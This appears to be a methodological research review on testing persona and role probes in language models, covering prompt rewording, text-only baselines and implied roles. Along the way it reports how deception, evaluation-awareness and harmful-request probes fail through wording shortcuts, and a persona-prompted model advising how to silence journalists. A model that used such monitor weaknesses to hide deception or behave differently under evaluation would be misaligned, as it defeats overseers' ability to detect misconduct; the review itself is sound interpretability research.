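Here *A* depends only on the prompt, *B* depends only on the question and answer, and *C* depends on how the prompt and answer fit together. When all the answers follow the same prompt, *A* is the same for each and can't affect their order. If *C* were zero, the AUROC would be the same under the persona prompt and the assistant prompt. The Cooney probe scored 0.328 and 0.991 on the same answers, so the fit between prompt and answer must matter a great deal.

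If Goldowsky-Dill RepE's original score of 0.862 had come only from the difference in prompts, it would have fallen to about 0.5 under any shared prompt. Under the assistant prompt, it fell only to 0.819. Losing the prompt cue therefore can't fully explain the much lower score under the persona prompt, and the clash between truthful answers and the persona probably contributes. But a clash doesn't hurt every probe. Zou RepE scored higher under the persona prompt (0.824) than under the assistant prompt (0.602).

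The truthful answers fit the assistant prompt and clash with the persona prompt, while the false answers do the opposite. Averaging the two AUROCs is therefore a crude way to balance the effect of fit. The averages are 0.63 for Goldowsky-Dill RepE, 0.66 for Cooney, 0.94 for DolusChat and 0.98 for the new probe. Raw scores would be better for this purpose than AUROCs, and a study of occupations could plan for it by crossing two prompts with two kinds of answer. If *s*(D, l) is the average score of lawyer-like answers after the doctor prompt, and so on, then

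effect of the answer = ½ [*s*(D, d) − *s*(D, l) + *s*(L, d) − *s*(L, l)]

effect of the prompt = ½ [*s*(D, d) − *s*(L, d) + *s*(D, l) − *s*(L, l)]

Each kind of answer fits one prompt and clashes with the other, so the effect of the clash cancels out if it is about equally strong under both prompts. The output of a probe that detected only the assigned role would change with the prompt but not with the answer.

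A serious weakness of removing the role prompt is that everything the probe detects must then come from the words of the question and answer. If the in-role answers contain "matey" or "presents with", a program that counts words might separate them from other answers just as well as the probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar comparison for sycophancy. A classifier using only word frequencies in the responses reached AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets from Gemma-3-12B-IT, within 0.03 of the activation probes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, and the activation probes scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher. Without the role prompt, a persona probe would have to beat the same kind of baseline.

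Removing the prompt may not remove the role from the model's activations either, because the model can infer it from the text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each response back under the original role prompt and under a plain assistant prompt, and measured how surprising the model found each token:

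surprise = −log *p*(token | everything before it)

Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt as under the role prompt, but the gap had narrowed by token 80. The curves show running averages that still include the hard-to-predict opening words, so the gap for individual tokens at that point was probably smaller than the curves suggest. G. attributes the decline to the model updating away from its default character as evidence for the role accumulates.

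G.'s experiment covers only three characters and one question, and it measures surprise, not a probe's score. But researchers could run a persona probe on the same texts, token by token. If the "pirate" score under the assistant prompt started low and rose as the surprise fell, it would reflect the wording or what the model had inferred from it. If the score under the role prompt was already high at the first token, it would have to come from the assignment.

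### Answers the model chose itself

Shared-persona prefill has another limitation, as does every test that supplies the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that a model's internal state when it actively chooses to lie may differ from its state when it reproduces existing text. Models sometimes disobey a prompt without prefilling, so it is possible to compare obedient and disobedient responses to the same prompt that the model produced itself.

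Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used this approach with honest and deceptive prompts. The prompts told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probes took their labels from the prompt. In 29% to 41% of the responses to the deceptive prompts, the model had answered correctly anyway. Kumar left these responses in the data and then scored them separately from the successful lies:

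| Model | AUROC for successful lies | AUROC for correct answers despite the deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probes separated correct answers under a deceptive prompt from honest answers just as well as they separated lies from honest answers. Wording doesn't seem to explain this, since a classifier that read only the text scored close to chance, at about 0.55 on the 4B model's responses and 0.48 on the 27B model's. Kumar concludes that the probes detect the model's state under a deceptive prompt rather than whether it lied. The result does show that these probes are poor detectors of whether the model lied, but it doesn't fully separate the assigned role from a readiness to play it, because the state they detect might include an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out.

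Even with scores this close to 1, the lies and the correct answers could still differ in degree. Comparing the two groups directly, within the deceptive prompt, would show whether they do.

For occupations, the role-play grades that Lu and colleagues collected would allow the same comparison. A researcher could check whether a lawyer probe scores fully role-playing answers higher than answers to the same question in which the model still identifies as an AI. Both groups would contain only text the model wrote itself. The researcher would need to exclude sentences such as "As an AI, I can't represent you" from scoring, or the probe could succeed just by detecting them. Later tokens might still carry some information from those sentences through attention.

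### Sarcasm, recital and translation

A model can also write something false, or repeat a lie, without deceiving anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about deception and similar behaviour in AI often go further than the evidence. As part of this argument, they built stress tests for two Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, one trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-play scenarios.

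In some of the tests, the model completes a factual sentence sarcastically, plays a game called Wrong Answers Only, or speaks as an alien or a medieval peasant. Others reuse lies from the role-play scenarios in a harmless setting. In one, the model plays an actor rehearsing a line in which a student invents the excuse that his grandmother had urgent surgery. In another, it translates into Spanish an employee's false claim to be ill, and in a third it paraphrases such a lie.

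Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest, so any response that a probe flagged as deceptive was a false positive. Both probes had false positive rates between 87% and 100% for sarcasm, Wrong Answers Only and recital, and below 36% for the alien, paraphrase and translation. For the medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of answers and the probe trained on instruction pairs flagged 4%.

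The recital result suggests that the probes respond more to the words of the lie than to the speaker's role, since an actor who recites a scripted excuse deceives no one. The lower rates for paraphrase and translation fit this explanation, because those tasks change the words. But in the printed examples, the model also adds comments about its paraphrase or translation, and averaging over the whole response would dilute the effect of the lie. The alien's low rate is also hard to interpret, because its answers may not have been false. In the printed example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

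Gupta and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other probes or models. Their tests also include no deceptive responses in the same settings, so they measure how often the probes wrongly flag responses as deceptive, but not whether the probes would still score deceptive responses higher than non-deceptive ones.

Researchers also disagree about how to label the peasant test. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest because the character doesn't know any better, while Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie because the default assistant knows it is false. A probe that flags both characters as lying therefore fails by the first standard and succeeds by the second. A doctor probe would raise the same problem if the prompt were "You are an actor rehearsing the part of a doctor". The assigned role is an actor but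 the lines are a doctor's, so a researcher would have to decide which counts as the enacted role before scoring the probe.

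## Reworded and indirect role assignments

A researcher can also reword the role assignment and still let the model write the answers. The researcher would train a probe on responses to "You are a doctor" and "You are a lawyer", then test it, without retraining, on responses to prompts that convey the same two roles in other words. If the probe had only learned to detect traces of the word "doctor", it should fail on prompts that don't contain it.

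How much such a test can show depends on what the rewording removes. The rewordings below are ordered roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| Rewording | Doctor example | What it removes | What could still give the role away |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence frame | "Answer as a doctor would." | The words "You are a" | The noun "doctor" |
| Synonym | "You are a physician." | The noun "doctor" | A noun with almost the same meaning |
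| Duties without the noun | "People come to you when they are ill. You examine them and prescribe treatment." | Every name for the role | Medical vocabulary |
| Third-person description | "Think of someone who examines sick people and prescribes treatment. How would she answer?" | The statement that the model has the role | Medical vocabulary |
| Interview | An interviewer asks what the interviewee does all day, hears "I examine sick people and prescribe treatment", and asks the next question. The model continues as the interviewee. | Any sentence that tells the model what its job is | Medical vocabulary in the interviewee's earlier answers |

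Researchers can change how a prompt names the role by using a new frame, a synonym or a list of duties. They can also change how the prompt assigns the role to the model by using a third-person description or an interview. They can make either kind of change alone or combine the two. For example, an interview in which the interviewee says "I am a doctor" avoids the direct instruction but still uses the noun.

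The third-person description also makes the assigned role less clear, because a model can answer a question about what a doctor would say without taking the role itself. A researcher should decide before scoring whether such a response counts as "doctor".

### Templates that still name the role

The easiest rewording test holds out a template. The probe trains on "You are a doctor" and "Act as a doctor", and the test uses "Please take the part of a doctor". A program that searches the prompt for "doctor" would score perfectly on this test, so a probe's success on it is very weak evidence about whether the probe relies on a shortcut.

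Longer templates often make the cue stronger. The template in *Persistent Personas?* names the persona four times, not counting any mention in the description, and some of the questions that follow also address the model by the persona's name. Lu and colleagues told the model that wrote their prompts to make each one a command to take on the role, so their five variants per role change the wording but not the format. The held-out prompts for the Granularity Axis repeated the same description of each role.

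Liang and colleagues' prompts for ten clinical roles would be easy to adapt, because each combines the role's name with background or guidance on how to behave. Deleting the name would leave a description of duties. Liang and colleagues also found that the roles' activations differed mostly in early and middle layers and converged in later ones. A reworded test could therefore give different results at different layers, so a researcher should report results from more than one layer.

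### Direct, third-person and interview formats

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared the direct, third-person and interview formats on demographic personas rather than occupations. In a sample of 47 papers that simulate people with language models, they found that 30 used direct prompts such as "You are a Hispanic woman", 14 used third-person prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman", and 4 used interviews. They combined each format with three ways of signalling the group: an ordinary description, a labelled category such as "gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". They used two phrasings of each combination.

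Five models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups. Lutz and colleagues counted each group's marked words, meaning words that appear significantly more often in its texts than in a reference group's. A high count can indicate stereotyping. The table gives the estimated change in the count for each single change to the prompt.

| Model | Interview instead of direct | Third person instead of direct | Second phrasing instead of first |
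|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −11.6 | −1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.1 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −3.7 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −3.5 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −15.3 | +2.7 | +1.8 |

The interview format lowered the count in every model, while the third-person format gave results close to those of the direct format. Indicating the group with a surname instead of an ordinary description also lowered the count, by 4.5 to 18.9 words.

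The prompt format sometimes had an extreme effect on behaviour. When an English prompt described the persona as Hispanic, OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English under the direct format, 99% under the third-person format and none under the interview format. Survey answers changed much less. In OLMo 2 7B, the average distance between the model's answers and those of the real group was 0.14 under the direct format and 0.12 under the interview format.

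Rewording a prompt within the same format can also change results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three wordings, all containing the same information, of a prompt that asks a model to act as a participant in a study. DeepSeek V3.2's score for simulating the participants varied between wordings by 13.3 percentage points on one study and by 1.3 points on another. The task instructions were reworded as well as the role, so the role's wording may account for only part of the variation.

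Average agreement between prompts can also hide important differences. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or ethnicity to a model, so the personas were the user's rather than the model's. Results correlated strongly across the six cues, but the choice of cue could change which groups a model appeared to treat differently.

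Rewording a role assignment can change the role the model enacts. Lutz and colleagues found that the interview format generally led to more role violations, in which the model refused or answered as an AI. In Gemma 3 27B, some combinations of prompt and group produced only violations. Lutz and colleagues removed all role violations before measuring stereotypes. If the score of a persona probe for doctors fell under the interview format, the probe might depend on the words "You are", or the model might have stopped acting as a doctor. Distinguishing these explanations would require a judge to grade the responses in each format.

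### How far a direction depends on its prompt

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe direction changes when only the prompt's wording changes. The probe was for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, so this is evidence about the method and not about roles.

Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as deployment, or ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a trial with human supervisors watching, and one deployment framing describes a private chat that nobody will grade. The task text is identical in every framing. Pairing each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gives 36 pairs, and each pair gives a difference-of-means direction between evaluation and deployment.

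Noël built these directions in ten models from four families, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The directions depended much more on the framings than on the tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction built from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the one built from the full set. Two directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.3749 (an angle of about 68 degrees).

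A persona study that trains on half of the questions and tests on the other half, with the same role prompts in both, repeats the comparison that gave 0.9995. The result shows that the direction is stable for those prompts, but not that other prompts for the same role would produce it.

Noël attributes 27.3% of the variation among directions to a part that all the pairs share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. This implies that two directions should have a cosine of about 0.27 if they share neither framing, 0.67 if they share only the evaluation framing and 0.59 if they share only the deployment framing. The predicted average over all pairs of directions is 0.375, which matches the measured average.

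The same figures suggest how much averaging would help. If a researcher averaged over *k* framings on each side, the shared part would make up roughly

0.273 / [0.273 + (0.399 + 0.315) / *k*]

of the direction's squared length. That is 28% with one framing, 66% with five and 79% with ten. This supports the practice of writing several prompts per role, though the numbers for roles could be quite different. Averaging also preserves whatever the prompts have in common. If all five prompts contain the word "doctor", their average will have less of each prompt's phrasing in it but just as much of the noun.

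The result may not apply to personas, for two reasons. First, Noël averaged activations over the prompt, including the framing itself, whereas most persona probes read only the response. Reading only the last token of the prompt gave a similar cosine of 0.352 between framings, so the framing's own tokens don't explain the disagreement, but Noël didn't test responses. Second, the framings differ in meaning, which may partly explain why the directions disagree. A monitored safety trial and a public leaderboard are both evaluations, but a model could reasonably represent them differently.

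Smaller rewordings may have less effect. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) changed one word in a prompt, from an assistant that "uses" emojis to one that "likes" them, and recomputed the direction. Adding the new direction to the model's activations affected its output in nearly the same way as adding the original, with slight differences in how strongly the persona appeared.

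### Treating prompts as a sample

The choice of framing also changed Noël's conclusions about the models. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test and deployment prompts, then correlated the scores with model size in four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of evaluation and deployment framings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. For one evaluation framing, changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had reported correlations with opposite signs, and both values fall within this range.

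Noël found that each pair's trend was fairly reproducible, even though it was a correlation over only four models. When Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a correction for using half the data.

Noël concludes that researchers should treat prompts as a sample from all the prompts they could have written, just as a survey treats its respondents as a sample of a population. The calculation comes from generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory. For *k* framing pairs and *n* sets of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

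*E*ρ²(*k*, *n*) = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/*k* + σ²(model × items)/*n* + σ²(residual)/(*kn*)]

A value of 1 means that the differences between models would be the same with new framings and items. The term σ²(model × framing) is large when the order of the models changes from one framing to another. In the Qwen2.5 models, it was 13.4 times the corresponding term for items. Reliability was 0.018 with one pair and one set of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

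By convention, 0.80 counts as adequate. Noël estimates that reaching it takes about nine pairs of framings if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest, and ten for the OLMo 2 models based on their own measured differences. For the Qwen2.5 models, the measured differences were so small that no number of framings would be enough. Treating the evaluation and deployment framings as separate samples puts the requirement at 56 evaluation framings. Noël also advises researchers to vary both sides of the contrast and to report the scores for every prompt and for a direction with no relevant content.

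These estimates come from very few models. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, but reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, so nine or ten is a rough guide at best. The advice to vary both sides applies to roles, because a study with ten prompts for "doctor" and one for "lawyer" would still produce a direction that depends heavily on the wording of the lawyer prompt.

The choice of instruction pair explained about 70% of the variation among the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, and it made a large difference on some tests. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC was 0.689 for the default honest and deceptive pair, 0.721 for the best single pair, and 0.797 when the best pair was chosen for each dataset with hindsight. On a test where the model has a reason to lie about facts it knows, the default pair scored 0.374 and the best one 0.697. On a game of convincing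 a user of something, the two pairs scored 0.984 and 0.985.

Of the 57 new pairs, 34 rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, for example as an identity, a role or a plain instruction. The other 23 covered particular behaviours such as white lies, forgery and joking, so the 70% includes differences in meaning as well as wording.

Different prompts also sometimes led to similar scores. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated strongly, at 0.84 to 0.97. Two directions with low cosine similarity can still rank responses similarly if the responses differ mainly along the component the directions share. A persona study should therefore compare both the directions and the scores from different prompts.

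### Harmful requests and benchmark questions

Rewording has exposed shortcuts in probes for other properties. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that classify a user's request as malicious or benign. They asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the original pattern. The table shows the percentage of requests the probes classified correctly for AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

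| Model | Original requests | Harmless content, same pattern | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes classified most of the harmless requests as malicious until the instruction pattern changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns rather than harmfulness. They also found that the probes reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

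The drop in the middle column is good evidence of a shortcut. The recovery is harder to interpret because every paraphrased request is harmless. A probe that labelled all unfamiliar text benign would show the same recovery, and these probes may have done something similar. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on malicious requests from one dataset and tested them on those in AdvBench, the probes detected at most 43.4%. A persona study should therefore reword both the doctor and the lawyer prompts and check that the probe still separates them.

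Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose and format of prompts independently. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, so a probe can score well by detecting multiple-choice formatting. Devbunova had a model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions without changing what the user wanted. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained in the usual way, classified 94.5% of these rewritten messages as evaluations and missed every evaluation prompt that read like conversation.

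Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational evaluation prompts. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect on the original probe, so the problem was the layout, not the formality.

The improvement doesn't prove that the second probe detects evaluation. The conversational evaluation prompts are opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, and Devbunova describes them as a stand-in. The probe could have learned to recognise that dataset, which appeared in both training and testing. This doesn't affect Devbunova's first result, which shows that the usual training data allowed a shortcut.

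Persona studies can avoid the equivalent problem by using every sentence frame with every role. If "You are" introduces half of the doctor prompts and half of the lawyer prompts, it can't help a probe tell them apart. This is harder when comparing a role with the default assistant, since "Respond as yourself" has no natural counterpart for a doctor. The prompts also still contain the role nouns, so a researcher still needs to know how well a probe could distinguish the roles from the words alone.

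### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts the role from the words of the prompt, with no access to what the model computes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a common version. It counts how often each word occurs in a prompt, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression to the results. This is a bag-of-words classifier, because it ignores word order, and the weighting is known as TF-IDF. Before the final conversion to a probability, its score is

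score = Σ weight(word) × count(word) × rarity(word) + constant

An input-embedding baseline fits an ordinary probe to the average of the prompt's input embeddings. A bag-of-words classifier has no weight for a synonym such as "physician" if the word was absent from its training data, but an embedding classifier may still classify it correctly because related words often have similar input embeddings. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses both baselines and adds classifiers for short character sequences and for surface statistics such as length and punctuation.

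*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) judges a probe by its margin over the strongest baseline:

margin = best probe accuracy − best baseline accuracy

In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a description conveyed. Chance was 10%, but word counts reached 54.6% and input embeddings 54.5%, so the probe beat these baselines by about 9 points. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, the probe for fitting advice personas beat input embeddings by 5.5 points.

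The researcher would fit the baselines to the original role prompts and run them on the reworded ones to see how hard a test each rewording is. If a bag-of-words classifier still identifies every role, as it would with "Answer as a doctor would", the rewording has kept the words that give the role away. If it fails on "physician" but the embedding baseline succeeds, a probe that also succeeds could be relying on the similarity between "physician" and "doctor". A description of the role's duties would be a harder test, unless the original prompts already mentioned patients and treatment.

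The baselines need enough training data for a fair comparison. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Persona studies often have five prompts per role and hundreds of responses. A bag-of-words classifier fitted to five prompts may do badly for lack of data, which would exaggerate the probe's advantage. A few hundred varied assignments per role would help, and a language model could write them cheaply.

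The comparison can also be unfair to the probe. On Noël's test prompts, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993, far above what the directions typically reached. But Noël trained the classifier on labels from the same set of prompts, whereas the directions came from other prompts. Noël takes the result as a warning about the test set, not as evidence against the probes.

Researchers can also design prompts that word counts can't tell apart. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* found an AUROC of 0.83 for TF-IDF and 0.97 for an activation-based method, and attributes the difference to phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine. For roles, one could compare "You are the doctor and the user is the patient" with "You are the patient and the user is the doctor". These sentences contain the same words, so single-word counts and average input embeddings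 can't separate them. A probe that consistently separated them would have to use information about who has which role.

### The meaning of the instruction

A doctor probe passes every test in this section if it works on synonyms, duties, third-person descriptions and interviews, beats the text-only baselines, and can tell the doctor from the patient when the words are the same. We could then reasonably conclude that the probe isn't tied to particular words. It could still be detecting that the prompt asks for a doctor, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning of an instruction. An accurate summary of the prompt would pass the same tests, whatever the model went on to write.

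Rewordings can still help with this question, because they change how often the model enacts the role. If occupations behave like the demographic personas in Gemma 3 27B, the interview format would produce many responses in which the model is assigned the role of a doctor but answers as an AI assistant. A researcher could then compare the probe's scores on these responses and on doctor-like answers to the same wording, just as with responses that do and don't follow a single role prompt.

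## Roles that are implied and never assigned

All the rewordings above still include the character's occupation in some form. A harder test leaves the role out, so the model has to infer it. The researcher trains a probe on responses to "You are a doctor" and "You are a lawyer", freezes it, and applies it to responses that follow no role instruction.

An implied role can come from facts about a person, as when the model's earlier answers mention a first night on the ward and a pager that never stopped. It can come from a situation, such as a story in which a plane passenger collapses and everyone turns to the model's character for help. It can also develop during a conversation, as a user keeps describing symptoms and the model gradually starts to sound like a doctor. In each case the model may enact the role of a doctor when no one assigned it. This was the rarer kind of mismatch in the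 invented set of 1,000 responses.

The prompt no longer supplies a label, so a judge has to grade the responses before the probe's scores mean anything.

| | Judge finds a doctor | Judge finds no doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe scores high | The probe works without an assignment | The probe responds to medical cues, or to a role that the model inferred but didn't enact |
| Probe scores low | The probe may depend on the assignment | The model never took up the role, so the low score is no evidence of a shortcut |

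### Facts about a person

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas from the past. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. In one condition, a system prompt stated the persona's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. In another, the system prompt was empty and the context contained up to 32 question-and-answer pairs in which the persona talked about its life without giving its name.

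Two more conditions used fine-tuning. One trained the model on 300 in-character answers. The other, Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer a character's answers to its own and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character. Both kinds of fine-tuned model still received the persona's system prompt during the main tests, so only the biographical facts implied a role without assigning it.

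To measure how fully the model adopted the persona, Sturgeon and colleagues asked it for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, sampling five answers to each question. A judge model counted how many of the 25 answers embodied the persona. The judge also rated answers to five open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, on a scale from 0 (generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character).

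| Condition | Answers that adopt the identity | Worldview score |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100.0% | 59.0 |
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 98.4% | 86.8 |
| No facts | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 4 facts | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 10 facts | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 20 facts | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 facts | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The averages combine very different results. With enough facts, the model adopted the more famous figures in 80% to 100% of its answers and some obscure ones in none. Other studies found adoption after fewer facts. *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that adoption rose steeply in the same model at around six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models, and adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts.

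No one seems to have run a frozen persona probe on these prompts, but they would suit one well because the textual evidence grows with every fact, while the model's answers hardly change for the first few facts and then change quickly. A probe whose score climbed steadily from the first fact would probably be tracking the text, and one whose score jumped when the answers did would more likely be tracking the role. The obscure figures would make good controls, since their prompts contain the same kind of facts but the model doesn't adopt the persona.

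Sturgeon and colleagues were interested in belief, so they used a truth probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements. They compared two kinds of statement that are false today. Darwin would have accepted the "era-believed" kind, for example that an invisible aether carries light, and rejected the "era-false" kind, for example that the Sun orbits the Earth. If Δ is the change in a statement's probe score when the model takes on the persona, then

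protection gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

At layer 56, the average gap was +0.46 with 32 facts, +0.86 with the system prompt, +0.93 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and +0.56 after Open Character Training. With the facts alone, the gap was positive for all 15 personas.

At layer 30, all the kinds of statement that Sturgeon and colleagues compared scored lower with the 32 facts in context. Era-believed statements fell least, by 0.50 against 1.38 for era-false ones, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the model came to believe in the aether. On another scale, where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised era-believed statements by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, facts and ordinary fine-tuning change what a model says much more than what it represents as true.

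The gap also seems a poor measure of whether the model has taken up the role. At layer 30 it was +0.88 with both 10 and 32 facts, although identity adoption doubled over that range. Facts drawn at random from the other 14 personas, which describe no single person, still produced a gap of +0.67, and encyclopaedia-style facts about +0.35. Roughly three-quarters of the effect in Llama therefore did not depend on a coherent character. In Qwen 3 8B, only the matched facts gave a positive gap. The Llama controls also appear to come from layer 30, which is an awkward choice because Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe fell to chance there when true and false statements appeared in a chat format. At layer 56 the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.92.

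In the challenge tests, which measure conduct, Sturgeon and colleagues inserted an era-believed claim as the persona's own words, had the user reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked a judge whether the model stood by the claim. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model defended 14.2% of era-believed claims, 0.5% of era-false ones and 64.9% of claims that were true both then and now. Open Character Training raised the rate for era-believed claims to 62.3%. With the system prompt or the biographical facts, the model defended claims less often than with either kind of fine-tuning.

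A model can withdraw a claim and stay in its role. In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin withdraws his statement about the aether, confessing that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Their prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so he is arguably playing the role well. A low rate of defending claims is therefore weak evidence that a persona has faded, and a study of implied roles needs a measure of behaviour suited to the role.

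### Claiming an identity and acting on it

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures two things that persona studies often treat as one. Persona-adoption depth is how firmly a model identifies as the persona, including when asked to step out of character. Value drift is how much its behaviour changes on questions that involve values, such as requests for harmful help.

Four ways of inducing a Voldemort persona in GPT-4.1 each produced a version that gave his name when asked who it was. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with a system prompt recommended turning the public against them. The version built from biographical facts refused to help, which suggests that it had taken on Voldemort's identity without much of his conduct.

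A frozen probe that scored the fact-based Voldemort highly would have transferred to an implied identity, but it might be useless for predicting the model's behavior. The equivalent for a doctor is a model that says it trained in Leeds but gives the same advice as an ordinary chatbot. The researcher has to decide beforehand whether the judge grades the model on claiming to be a doctor, on acting like one, or on both separately.

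Berczi and colleagues found several personas with a strong identity and little change in values. One was Marie Curie, and another was Spiral, a mystical voice that a short seed text can bring out in GPT-4o. As Spiral, the model refused all 40 harmful requests. A third, Thor, had first appeared spontaneously in models that the UK AI Security Institute was studying. When Berczi and colleagues brought it back, the model called itself Thor in all eight answers and also refused all 40 requests, though it slipped back into the assistant's manner under closer questioning. They found no case in which values changed but identity didn't.

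The absence of value drift in Curie is less informative than it sounds, because five of the six components measure movement towards harm or misalignment, and both Curie and a default assistant would refuse to help with a crime. A doctor and a lawyer would also score near zero on such a scale, however well the model played them. The scores also depended on wording. One measure of Voldemort's tendency to explain away his modern knowledge fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when an open question replaced a leading one.

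Models also differ in how readily they adopt a persona. With a system prompt for Voldemort, adoption depth was 0.96 out of 1 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5. If a Voldemort probe scored low on Claude, the most likely reason would be that Claude wasn't playing Voldemort.

### A situation that calls for a role

The advice personas in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* are roles that a situation implies. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, and both help the person think for themselves. An Enabler also comforts and a Doomer also challenges, but neither helps the person do this. A Technician gives neutral, practical help.

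The situations are 1,652 real requests for advice. To decide which approach fitted each one, the study had a judge model classify a human reply that the online community had favoured. If the reply was classified as Enabler, the study set the target to Healer, and if it was classified as Doomer, the study set the target to Stoic, which left three targets. The probe predicted the target from the end of the prompt, before Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had written anything.

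| Target | Found by the probe | Matched by the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | 64% | 32% |
| Stoic | 75% | 5% |
| Technician | 57% | 56% |
| Average | 65.4% | 30.8% |

The 34.6-point gap between the averages compares what the probe detected with what the model did. It is widest for the Stoic, where the probe usually detected that people would challenge the person, but the model almost never did so constructively. A persona probe that scored high at this point would correctly identify the situation but misidentify the role the model then took.

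Part of this gap comes from the scoring. The probe chose among three answers, while the judge could give a reply any of five labels, two of which always counted as misses. The targets also record what a popular commenter did. A model trained to reassure people in almost any situation may detect that commenters would be blunt and still reply gently.

The input-embedding baseline reached 59.9%, 5.5 points below the probe. Guessing would give 33.3%, so about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance was available before the model had processed the text. This split is approximate because the baseline may have included a few tokens from outside the person's post. Later layers also added little, as accuracy was about 61% after the second layer and never rose above 66%.

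Training changed how closely the model's replies matched their targets, but probe accuracy did not follow the same pattern. After the model learned to imitate human advice, a new probe reached 67.8% accuracy, the highest of eight versions of the model, while the match between replies and targets fell to 23.4%, the lowest. The version whose replies matched best, at 44.9%, had the lowest probe accuracy, at 62.3%. The differences in probe accuracy are within the margin of error, but they give no sign that more accurate probes go with better replies.

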